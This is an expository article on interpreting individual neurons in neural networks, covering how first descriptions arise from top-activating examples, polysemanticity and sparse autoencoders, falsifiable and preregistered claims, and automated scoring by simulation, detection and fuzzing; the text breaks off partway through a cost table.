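# How to Tell a Verified Explanation of a Neuron from a Loose Description

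## What a neuron is and how a first description of it arises

An artificial neural network consists of many small arithmetic units called neurons, whose settings come from training on data instead of from a programmer. In neuron interpretation, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to work out what single neurons in a trained network do. They usually describe a neuron with a short phrase. For example, a researcher notices that one neuron in an image model gives high values on pictures of snow, and labels it "snow".

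A phrase of this kind may be only a loose description, which fits the examples its writer has seen but hasn't been tried on anything else. It becomes a verified explanation when somebody states it as a claim about a definite range of inputs and the claim passes tests it could have failed. The two are hard to tell apart in writing because their wording may be identical.

### What a neuron computes

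A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, the nonlinearity. Training sets the weights. A common nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the neuron outputs

a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

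and this number a is its activation. (Most networks also add a constant to the sum.)

Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a case with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666

The sum is positive, so the activation is 0.666, nearly all of it due to the third input. A neighbouring neuron receives the same three inputs with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, so its activation is 0. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero or another stated threshold.

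Real networks vary this scheme. In a convolutional image network, a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a map of activations. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree over whether "neuron" means the whole unit or one position in its map. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has one activation per token. In many recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through a nonlinearity and multiplies the results. The product is the neuron's activation. It can be positive or negative, and some researchers describe each sign, or "pole", separately. The neuron then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use as input.

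### From top examples to a phrase

A neuron doesn't come with a label. To find one, a researcher usually runs the network over a large collection of texts or images, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks at those with the highest activations. The phrase that sums up these top-activating examples is the first description.

Few people now do the reading by hand. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) counts 86,016 neurons in just six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model. All 32 layers together have about 459,000. A second language model, the explainer, can write the phrases instead. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a procedure that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. The network processes 50,000 texts, and the explainer receives the 20 that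 activate the neuron most, along with the neuron's activation on every token. The OpenAI team found that top examples produced better descriptions than random ones.

There are other ways to get a first description of a neuron in an image model. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan proposed constructing the input that most activates a neuron instead of searching for it. The method starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step to raise the activation, while holding the image's overall size fixed. In a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for early neurons and whole digits for late ones. Network Dissection compares the regions of each image where a unit's activation is in its top 1 per cent with regions that a separate program has marked as "plane", "fur" and so on. The unit gets the label whose regions overlap best with its own, measured as the shared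 area divided by the combined area. The label can therefore only be a concept that the program is able to mark.

All these methods look at the extreme end of a neuron's behaviour, and a handful of extreme examples leaves a lot open. Suppose, to take an invented case, that a neuron's six highest activations fall in these sentences:

- The ruling overturned the conviction on procedural grounds.
- Counsel for the defendant appealed the ruling within thirty days.
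- In a unanimous ruling, the court upheld the statute.
- The tribunal issued its ruling on the matter of costs.
- Pending a ruling, neither party may dispose of the assets.
- The judge's ruling cited two earlier decisions.

"Law", "formal prose", and "the word 'ruling'" each fit all six court cases. Someone who has just read them will probably write down "law", but the other two descriptions fit the list equally well. Only sentences outside the list can distinguish the three. "My landlord lost in small claims and has to pay me back" is about law, but it is not formal and does not contain "ruling". "The committee regrets that it cannot extend the deadline" fits only "formal prose". "The ruling party lost nine seats" contains "ruling" but is not about a court case.

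If the collection of texts is broad, the list is evidence against "formal prose". Formal writing about medicine or tax is common, so a neuron that fired equally on all formal prose would be unlikely to fill its top six with passages about courts. The list is no evidence against "formal prose" if the collection consists mostly of court reports. It is little evidence if the neuron fires weakly on all formal prose and strongly on some of it, because sorting by activation keeps only the strong cases.

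A real neuron's top examples can fit more than one description. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system of cooperating language models for describing neurons, gives two descriptions of neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier automatic method linked the neuron to the names of places in the United States, while the new system linked it to towns, cities and populated places anywhere in the world, in any language or script. A list of top examples full of American towns would support both descriptions.

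One defence of describing a neuron from only its strongest activations is that the weak ones may hardly matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, found that neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

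How far this carries over to other models is in dispute. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with the same limit on the rise in error. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number of their neurons on each token. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even on the Goodfire figures, the strong firings form a band several per cent wide, while the top 20 texts out of 50,000 are 0.04 per cent. A description that fits those 20 texts may fail in the rest of the band.

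### Polysemantic neurons and the turn to features

For some neurons, no single phrase seems to fit. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers described a small language model in their article series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Most automatic methods still assume one concept per neuron, an assumption that Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues call flawed in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025).

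Polysemantic neurons also make it hard to follow a computation from one layer to the next. If a neuron with five meanings feeds a neuron with five others, the single weight between them may stand for 25 different connections between meanings, as *What are polysemantic neurons* points out.

The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two, since superposition is a hypothesis about why researchers observe polysemanticity. Early results on explaining neurons were poor. The same post reports that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

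If concepts are directions, it makes sense to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to do this. It takes the list of activations x from one layer of the original network and rebuilds it as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f says how much of that direction is present. The number of directions m is usually much larger than the number of activations in x, but training pushes nearly all the f values to zero on any one input. Researchers read each direction as one concept and call it a feature. The f value is the feature's activation. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

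Features, like neurons, are unlabeled. Someone still has to collect the inputs on which f is highest, read them and write a phrase, and six sentences about court rulings would be just as ambiguous for a feature as for a neuron. So researchers also applied their tests of neuron descriptions to features, and later tests for features apply to neurons too.

Learned features tend to score as more interpretable than neurons in standard evaluations cited by *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). That paper's main point, however, is that many features from transcoders (relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer computes) are "neurons in disguise". *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, did worse than even principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In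 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), however, Arora, Wu and colleagues criticize recent work on tracing computations for not including neurons even as a baseline.

In 2026 several researchers returned to studying neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of superposition, one of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, but concedes that this figure, which comes from preliminary audits, depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". At the end of November inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

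Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still fire on unrelated inputs in different texts, because the result concerns what a neuron adds to the output on one occasion rather than when it fires.

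### Four claims behind one phrase

The phrase "law neuron" can stand for at least four claims:

- When the neuron fires. Its activation is high on text about law and low on other text. A reliable correlation is enough to make this true.
- What in the input causes the firing. Some property of the text, perhaps the word "ruling", makes the difference: change it and the activation falls, change the rest and the activation stays.
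- What the firing does to the output. When the neuron is active, the model gives more probability to, say, legal terms as the next word than it otherwise would.
- How the weights produce it. Certain earlier neurons, with certain weights, add up to a high activation on legal text and a low one elsewhere.

None of the first three guarantees another. In a collection where "ruling" appears only in court reports, "fires on text about law" correctly describes when the neuron fires, even if the word alone causes it to fire. A neuron that fires on legal text may push the model toward any kind of continuation, or may have no effect on the output.

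Shone and Dunlap give an example of a neuron whose effect is simpler than its inputs suggest. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the model's prediction when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and also when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic because its inputs mix computer security with scripture, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. The automatic description of when it activates does not mention John. That description may be accurate about when the neuron fires, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the neuron contributes to the output.

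The claim about weights is the most demanding. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, Olah describes understanding pieces of a network well enough to write their weights by hand. Work on curve detectors in an image model has come close to this standard. At the time, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and similar settings), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

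### Where a wrong description does harm

People act on these phrases. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their top-activating passages, their automatic descriptions and a readout of what each adds to the output. They then used the neurons to flag harmful text, steer models and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If an auditor relies on a neuron labelled "threats of violence" that actually fires on the word "kill", the neuron will flag a programmer's note about killing a process and miss a threat that doesn't use the word.

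Editing a model based on a description carries a similar risk. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment with MAIA, a system in which a language model runs its own tests on image neurons. MAIA selected neurons that responded to a dog breed regardless of the background, and a simple classifier that used only those neurons did better on test images than one that used all the neurons. If the selected neurons had actually responded to snow or sand behind the dog, the same edit would have removed the useful neurons and kept the misleading ones.

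Descriptions also affect which neurons researchers study. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort groups of neurons into eight classes of behaviour, and it put 42.3 per cent of the groups under common phrases and 3.7 per cent under retrieval and computation. They warn that these labels "may be inaccurate or overly broad". A researcher looking for neurons that do arithmetic would start with the retrieval and computation groups, and would miss any arithmetic group that the language model had put under common phrases.

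## Writing the description as a claim that can fail

A researcher can check a label such as "law neuron" only after stating what result would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that many interpretability researchers skipped this step and relied too heavily on pictures and striking examples, which can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the examples match what it does. They proposed adopting Karl Popper's standard for science, that a claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

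### What intuition got wrong about single neurons

In one of their two case studies, on single neurons, Leavitt and Morcos argue that showing the inputs that most excite a neuron encourages people to assume that these inputs are typical of what the neuron responds to, that the neuron does one separable part of the network's work, and that its behaviour is representative of the whole network.

Any of these assumptions can be false. Suppose a neuron responds to images of random noise, which look like television static. A method that constructs the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, the average of all such images, and nobody would guess "static" from that. Experiments on class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds to some classes of input more than others, gave evidence against the other two assumptions. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty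 on selectivity, the networks mostly worked as well as those trained without it, and some worked better. Other researchers deleted a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a text is positive or negative, and the network could still label sentiment almost as well.

In another cited study, however, deleting neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than deleting less selective ones. None of these results shows that "sentiment" wrongly describes when the neuron fires.

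Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating falsifiable hypotheses, being more skeptical of results the more intuitive they feel, measuring instead of relying on inspection, and testing whether an explanation helps people. They illustrate the first recommendation by improving a bad hypothesis in steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network) cannot fail, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The hypothesis that feature-selective neurons exist can fail, but finding some would tell us little about whether the network uses them. A better hypothesis is that deleting them lowers accuracy. The strongest version specifies the feature, the inputs and the size of the effect: deleting neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. It also includes a competing hypothesis that the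 network relies more on combinations of neurons. If that is true, deleting the combinations should do more damage.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that intervention-based research now more often states weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses. They add that many claims still fall short, because intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input but not on a similar one.

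### Wording that survives any result

Vague wording can also make a description hard to refute. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined the descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL under OpenAI's automatic procedure. More than 30 per cent of these descriptions contain the phrase "related to". One of them, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

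Another common pattern, "X, specifically Y", can be read as a claim about all of X or only about Y. Suppose a researcher's notes call a neuron "kind of about years", and an explainer rewrites this as "years, specifically four-digit years", a real description from the GPT-2 XL collection. A defender of the description can point to "specifically four-digit" if the neuron ignores "the nineties", and to "years" if it fires. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" is even harder to refute, since "mostly" excuses any single exception. Even "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't specify whether 2000 and 2003 are included.

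Huang and colleagues repair this by treating a description as a set of strings (pieces of text). Let S be the set of strings that fit description E, let a(q) be the neuron's activation on input q, and let Q be the collection of test inputs. The claim that E explains the neuron then becomes:

for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S

A claim that uses "if and only if" can fail in two ways. If the description is "years between 2000 and 2003", the neuron may not fire on "2001", or it may fire on "pizza". Huang and colleagues call the first a Type I error and the second a Type II error.

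The set S is usually infinite. It contains "2002", "the year before 2003" and endless other ways of naming the same year, so a tester can only check a finite sample. Huang and colleagues suggest the strings "2000" to "2003" as members and "pizza" and "$5.75" as non-members. A neuron could pass this test and still fail to fire on "the year before 2003", so the result supports a claim about digits more than a claim about years. A neuron that fires on every four-digit number would also pass, because neither non-member is a four-digit number.

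Bare strings also leave out context. One GPT-2 XL neuron has the description "days of the week". Huang and colleagues placed each of their test words in a sentence, and when they analysed the errors, they found that the neuron also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it misses don't follow "on". No bare list of day names could have revealed this, so the members of S have to be strings with their surrounding text.

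### From "kind of about years" to a testable claim

Turning the researcher's note into a claim takes six choices. One is the range of inputs, which "kind of about years" leaves out. Here the range is sentences of English prose, excluding code, tables and other languages. A wide range makes a claim more useful and easier to refute. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to web text. That result would not have refuted a claim limited to chats.

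The researcher must also decide how high an activation counts as firing. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas use anything above zero for a language network and the top 0.5 per cent of activations for an image network. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco found in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that moving the threshold changes which kinds of label a neuron receives. A percentile threshold also fixes the share of tokens that count as firing. If that share is 0.5 per cent and only 0.2 per cent of tokens are years, at least 60 per cent of the firings must fall on something else, whatever the neuron does. For the years neuron, a better threshold is a quarter of the highest activation in the texts the researcher has already read.

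Predictions can be graded or yes-or-no. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE feature that fires weakly on "Monday" alone and strongly on days of the week within full sentences. A yes-or-no test with a low threshold would count both as successes. A graded claim, such as "the more recent the year, the higher the activation", can fail in more ways, but it requires someone to predict numbers. The years claim in this report will be yes-or-no.

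Inputs that should not activate the neuron are most informative when they nearly fit the description. "1987 crates" is a harder test than "pizza" because it has the same digits as a year. In models such as GPT-2, a neuron's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the context must show that 1987 is a quantity before the number appears. "The warehouse holds 1987 crates" does this, but in "1987 crates arrived" the word "crates" comes too late to affect the activation on "1987".

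A rival description fits the known examples equally well but makes different predictions elsewhere. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article could be detecting "doctor" or "male". The model is biased if the neuron detects "doctor" but may not be if it detects "male". Sentences like those in the training data can't show which it detects, so the test needs a sentence about a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor. For the years neuron, one rival is "any four-digit number". Another, suggested by the "days of the week" neuron, is "any time expression straight after 'in'".

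With these choices made, the note becomes: "In English prose, the neuron's activation exceeds a quarter of its previous maximum on years from 1900 to 2099 that are written in four digits and used as dates, and on nothing else." Ten invented sentences can test it:

| Sentence | The claim | "Any four-digit number" | "Time expression after 'in'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | fires | fires | fires |
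| The 1987 election went to a second round. | fires | fires | silent |
| By 2003 the factory had closed. | fires | fires | silent |
| Her lease runs out in 2031. | fires | fires | fires |
| Since 1974 the tower has leaned further. | fires | fires | silent |
| The warehouse holds 1987 crates. | silent | fires | silent |
| Dial extension 2003 for the front desk. | silent | fires | silent |
| The lake froze in January. | silent | silent | fires |
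| Flared trousers came back in the nineties. | silent | silent | fires |
| The soup needs more salt. | silent | silent | silent |

A prediction that the neuron will fire is correct only if it fires on the year itself, and a prediction that it will stay silent is correct only if its activation doesn't exceed the threshold on any token in the sentence.

The last choice is the result that would refute the claim. Read strictly, "if and only if" fails at a single error. A researcher who expects some noise might allow one error in ten, which weakens the claim from "always" to "nearly always". Somebody guessing by coin flips would do that well with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent. Allowing two errors would be a mistake here, because a neuron that detects any four-digit number gets eight of the ten sentences right. (Ten sentences are enough to illustrate the method but not for a serious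 test: Huang and colleagues used about 20 words or phrases per description for the predicted firings alone.)

The real GPT-2 XL neuron fired on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power, but not on "2003" in the phrase "re-entry in 2003". It also fired in a sentence about revamping a website. The claim and both rival descriptions predict the opposite in the last two cases. Comparing descriptions can show which one predicts best, but all of them may be wrong.

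### Fixing the claim before the test

Someone who has seen these three results could propose "years of the twentieth century, and some words about websites". This description fits all three because that person wrote it to fit them. It may be true, but only new sentences can test it.

Researchers guard against this kind of rewriting with preregistration, which means writing down the hypothesis, the threshold and the decision rule before looking at the data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues for numerical thresholds of this kind. If a claim misses its threshold, its author cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. The study credits three of its most useful results to thresholds that made failures obvious.

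Automatic methods make the problem worse because they can easily generate many wordings. NeuronScope generates eight candidate wordings per round for up to five rounds, for a total of up to 40. Suppose that 40 unrelated descriptions each did no better than coin flips on the ten sentences above. The chance that at least one would pass is 1 − (1 − 11/1,024)⁴⁰, or about 35 per cent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is still useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because the low cost makes unrecorded searching easy. Researchers remain free to explore as long as they label it as exploration, and they should disclose how many versions they tried.

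Preregistration also makes an unwelcome result more credible. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a prediction about the geometry of SAE features in the language model Gemma. The paper fixed its hypotheses, its analysis and the smallest effect that would count before the measurements were inspected, and the result went against the prediction.

### Descriptions with several parts

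If the years neuron does fire on some words about websites, an accurate description needs an "or". NeuronScope produces such descriptions for polysemantic neurons. A language model drafts broad descriptions from the texts that activate the neuron most, then splits them into separate conditions, each of which could be false by itself. A clustering step groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. The same language model then rewords each condition several times, and the system keeps the version that best predicts the activations. The descriptions had about five conditions on average for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 for neurons in two smaller models. The rewording step raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10.

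A part does not always add anything to the others. Neuron 12085, the one for place names, has three parts: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. Joined by "or", they make almost the same claim as the third part alone. A part can also be lost between the drafts and the final description. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, one draft concerned calculation and words such as "Compute", but the six final parts are all about programming code. The final description therefore implies that the neuron does not activate on "Compute" in ordinary prose, which someone should check.

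A more general danger of adding parts is that any description fits if it has enough "or" clauses. In the extreme case, a description could list every input seen so far and predict nothing about the next one. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection from single concepts to formulas with "and", "or" and "not", and kept its overlap score (shared area divided by combined area). The average overlap rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of this increase reflected real discoveries, such as a unit labeled "bullring" that turned out to detect sports fields in general.

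Adding an "or" clause to a description can raise its overlap with the neuron's firing even when the clause fits poorly. Suppose the description and the firing share an area I and together cover an area U, so the overlap is I/U. If a new clause covers a further area h where the neuron fires and m where it doesn't, the overlap becomes (I + h)/(U + m), which is higher whenever h/m is greater than I/U. At an overlap of 0.059, the clause improves the score even if the neuron is silent on 94 per cent of the added area.

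Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco observed the effect in an image network (*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, 2021). Formulas of three concepts had higher overlap than single concepts for 99.8 per cent of 512 units. They then measured how often a unit fired on its described concept when an image contained it, which is close to the precision of the explanation. By that measure, the longer formulas did better for only 43 per cent of the units.

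Choosing the best of several descriptions also inflates scores. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* gives each neuron five descriptions and measures how well each separates fitting texts from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five averaged 0.85, while single descriptions from OpenAI's procedure averaged 0.64. But the best of five descriptions taken at random from other neurons reached 0.65, so that is the fairer baseline for PRISM's 0.85, which is still well above it. The average over all five PRISM descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as for OpenAI's single descriptions.

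A long "or" list can also stand in for one concept that the describer had no word for. Mu and Andreas's method labelled one unit "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because its vocabulary had no entry for vertical rails. A picture of a garden fence would distinguish "vertical rails" from that list, since a fence fits only the first description. Researchers can fix all these problems by testing each part of a description as a separate claim about when the neuron will fire and when it will stay silent. If one part is "words about websites", the neuron should fire on sentences like "The homepage loads slowly". If it doesn't fire on that sentence and similar ones, the researcher should drop that part.

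### English or a formal language

Huang and colleagues doubt that English is the right language for describing neurons. They write that one could restrict it to a less ambiguous fragment, but that readers would then need training to interpret it, and an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

A formal language works well for describing a neuron that responds to spelling. A short program can check whether a string contains four digits starting with 19 or 20, and people won't disagree about the result. But the same program accepts "1987 crates". To exclude that phrase, the program would have to test whether the number refers to a year, which would make the description vague again.

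Boggust and colleagues tried a compromise that they call semantic regexes. Their notation uses a "symbol" for an exact string, a "lexeme" for all forms of a word, and a "field" for a category of meaning. A feature that fires on "expected to" and its variants becomes [:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]. On SAE features from two language models, these descriptions were about as accurate as English ones and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two English methods. They also varied less when the explainer was given different samples of a feature's examples. It produced identical descriptions 33.6 per cent of the time, against 12.2 and 0 per cent for the English methods.

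The team also asked 24 AI experts to read a description and write three phrases that would activate the feature and one near miss that would not. For 9 of 12 features, participants did as well or better with the notation than with English. One English description mentioned hours "in the 'p.m.' format", and a reader took it to mean any time in the evening. The notation showed "p.m." as an exact string, and everyone included it. Participants needed only a short introduction to the notation, which weakens the worry about training. However, they were all experts from one institution, and the features had accurate descriptions in both forms.

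The notation did not remove vagueness. The description [:field musician:] belongs to a feature that fires on names such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would reasonably expect it to fire on "guitarist". For the years neuron, [:field year:] would be no clearer than the English word "year" about whether "the nineties" counts. A program is the better choice when spelling alone decides whether an input fits. If the decision depends on meaning, a plain English sentence with sorted examples, like the ten above, is easier to read than a formula and leaves less room for dispute.

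## Scoring predictions on held-out inputs

A researcher can check ten sentences about years by hand, but not ten sentences for each of several hundred thousand neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the check in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their paper describes the OpenAI procedure that produced "years, specifically four-digit years", which also tests the descriptions it writes. A language model uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on other text, and the description scores well if the predictions match the real activations.

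### Simulating a neuron

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. GPT-4, as the explainer, receives the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, laid out as a list of tokens and numbers, and writes a short description.
3. GPT-4, now as the scorer, receives the description and some excerpts that the explainer did not see, without their activations. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
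4. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the simulation score.

The sizes in this list come from *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). Atkinson and Feucht instead report 50,000 texts and 20 top examples.

Huang and colleagues describe the scoring set as ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five are included because most neurons fire so rarely that ten random excerpts might not contain any firings. The random five are there to catch overly broad descriptions, which lead the scorer to predict firings in ordinary text.

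The correlation is Pearson's r. For real activations a₁ to aₙ with mean ā, and predictions s₁ to sₙ with mean s̄,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

A value of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a value of 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. Suppose that a neuron's activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, 0 and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. Both means are about 1.67. On the third token the activation is 6.33 above its mean and the prediction is 8.33 above, so this token adds 6.33 × 8.33, or about 52.8, to the sum on top. The four tokens where both numbers are zero add about 2.8 each. The fifth, where the scorer missed a weak firing, subtracts about 0.6. The total is 63.3, the two sums under the root are 51.3 and 83.3, and

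r = 63.3 / √(51.3 × 83.3) ≈ 0.97

The scorer missed one of the neuron's two firings and still got r = 0.97, because the missed firing was weak. If it had predicted 10 on both tokens, it would have found both firings, but r would have dropped to about 0.81. Strong activations therefore affect the score far more than weak ones. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't affect it, so predictions of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 would also give 0.97.

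### What the scores were in GPT-2 XL

The OpenAI team described and scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores were lower in later layers.

According to Huang and colleagues, about 1,700 neurons scored 0.8 or more, and they drew 300 of these for their own tests. That is about 0.55 per cent of the network. OpenAI announced "over 1,000" for the same network and threshold, which is compatible but less precise. Descriptions captured more than half of the variation for 5,203 neurons, but that requires a correlation of only about 0.71. OpenAI said that most of the well-explained neurons "are not very interesting".

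The team also paid contractors to write descriptions. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's were worse, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* notes that both scored low. So the explainer can't be the whole problem. A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the scorer misread it, or that no short phrase fits the neuron. A high score doesn't prove that the scorer used the description, because some rules that ignore it also score well.

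Some evidence suggests that the score measures something real. Atkinson and Feucht report that people who compared descriptions tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones. The OpenAI team also searched one layer for directions that were easier to describe than its neurons. They wrote a description of a random direction, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the scorer's predictions, and repeated. The layer's neurons scored 0.147 on average, while the directions found by the search averaged 0.718. High scores are therefore possible when a simple description exists, though the search was designed to raise the score.

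The layout of the examples matters too, at least for weaker explainers. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the list of tokens and numbers with the plain text followed by its most strongly activating tokens. The average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4.

OpenAI warned that even high-scoring descriptions "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts", meaning texts unlike those in the test. The method finds a correlation between a description and a neuron's activations but does not examine what produces them. So the description "text about law" could score well for a neuron that detects the word "ruling" but fail on news about a ruling party.

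### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that SAE features don't require this. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation is between firing and not firing. They therefore ask the scorer yes-or-no questions.

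In detection, the scorer reads the description and a passage, then decides whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether those are the tokens where the feature fires. To make the wrongly marked passages, Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features, takes text where the feature does not fire and marks the same proportion of tokens at random.

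A suitable score for both tests is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × ( TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) )

TP is the number of activating passages the scorer accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of silent or wrongly marked passages it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A scorer that accepts 80 of 100 activating passages and rejects 95 of 100 silent ones gets ½ × (0.80 + 0.95) = 0.875, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

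Plain accuracy on ordinary text would be useless because activating passages make up less than 0.01 per cent of the relevant text for a typical feature. A scorer that always answered "no" would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. Paulo and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages, since plain and balanced accuracy are equal when the groups are the same size. They take ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range, so weak firings count as much as strong ones.

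A description can score well on detection even if it matches the right passages for the wrong reason. "Text about law" could get a perfect score for a feature that fires only on the word "ruling", as long as all the activating passages are court reports and none of the others are about law.

Fuzzing focuses on the marked word and is less sensitive to its context. For a unit like the GPT-2 XL neuron that fires on days of the week only after "on", the description "days of the week" will do well in fuzzing, because the correctly marked tokens are days and random tokens rarely are. Detection can expose the mistake, but only if the passages where the neuron doesn't fire include some like "Thursday is my day off", which the scorer would wrongly accept. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, since a description that does well in fuzzing and badly in detection probably has the right tokens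 but the wrong contexts.

The choice of silent passages limits what both tests can show. If the wrongly marked passages come from unrelated text, the scorer can reject many of them by topic without checking which word is marked, so the description "text about law" may pass fuzzing too. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the tests, acknowledges that randomly chosen counterexamples provide little information about precision.

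Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against about 700 passages on a four-point scale to see which test agrees best with human judgment. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the human ratings, and the estimated cost with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature.

| Test | The scorer's task | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with human ratings |
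|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
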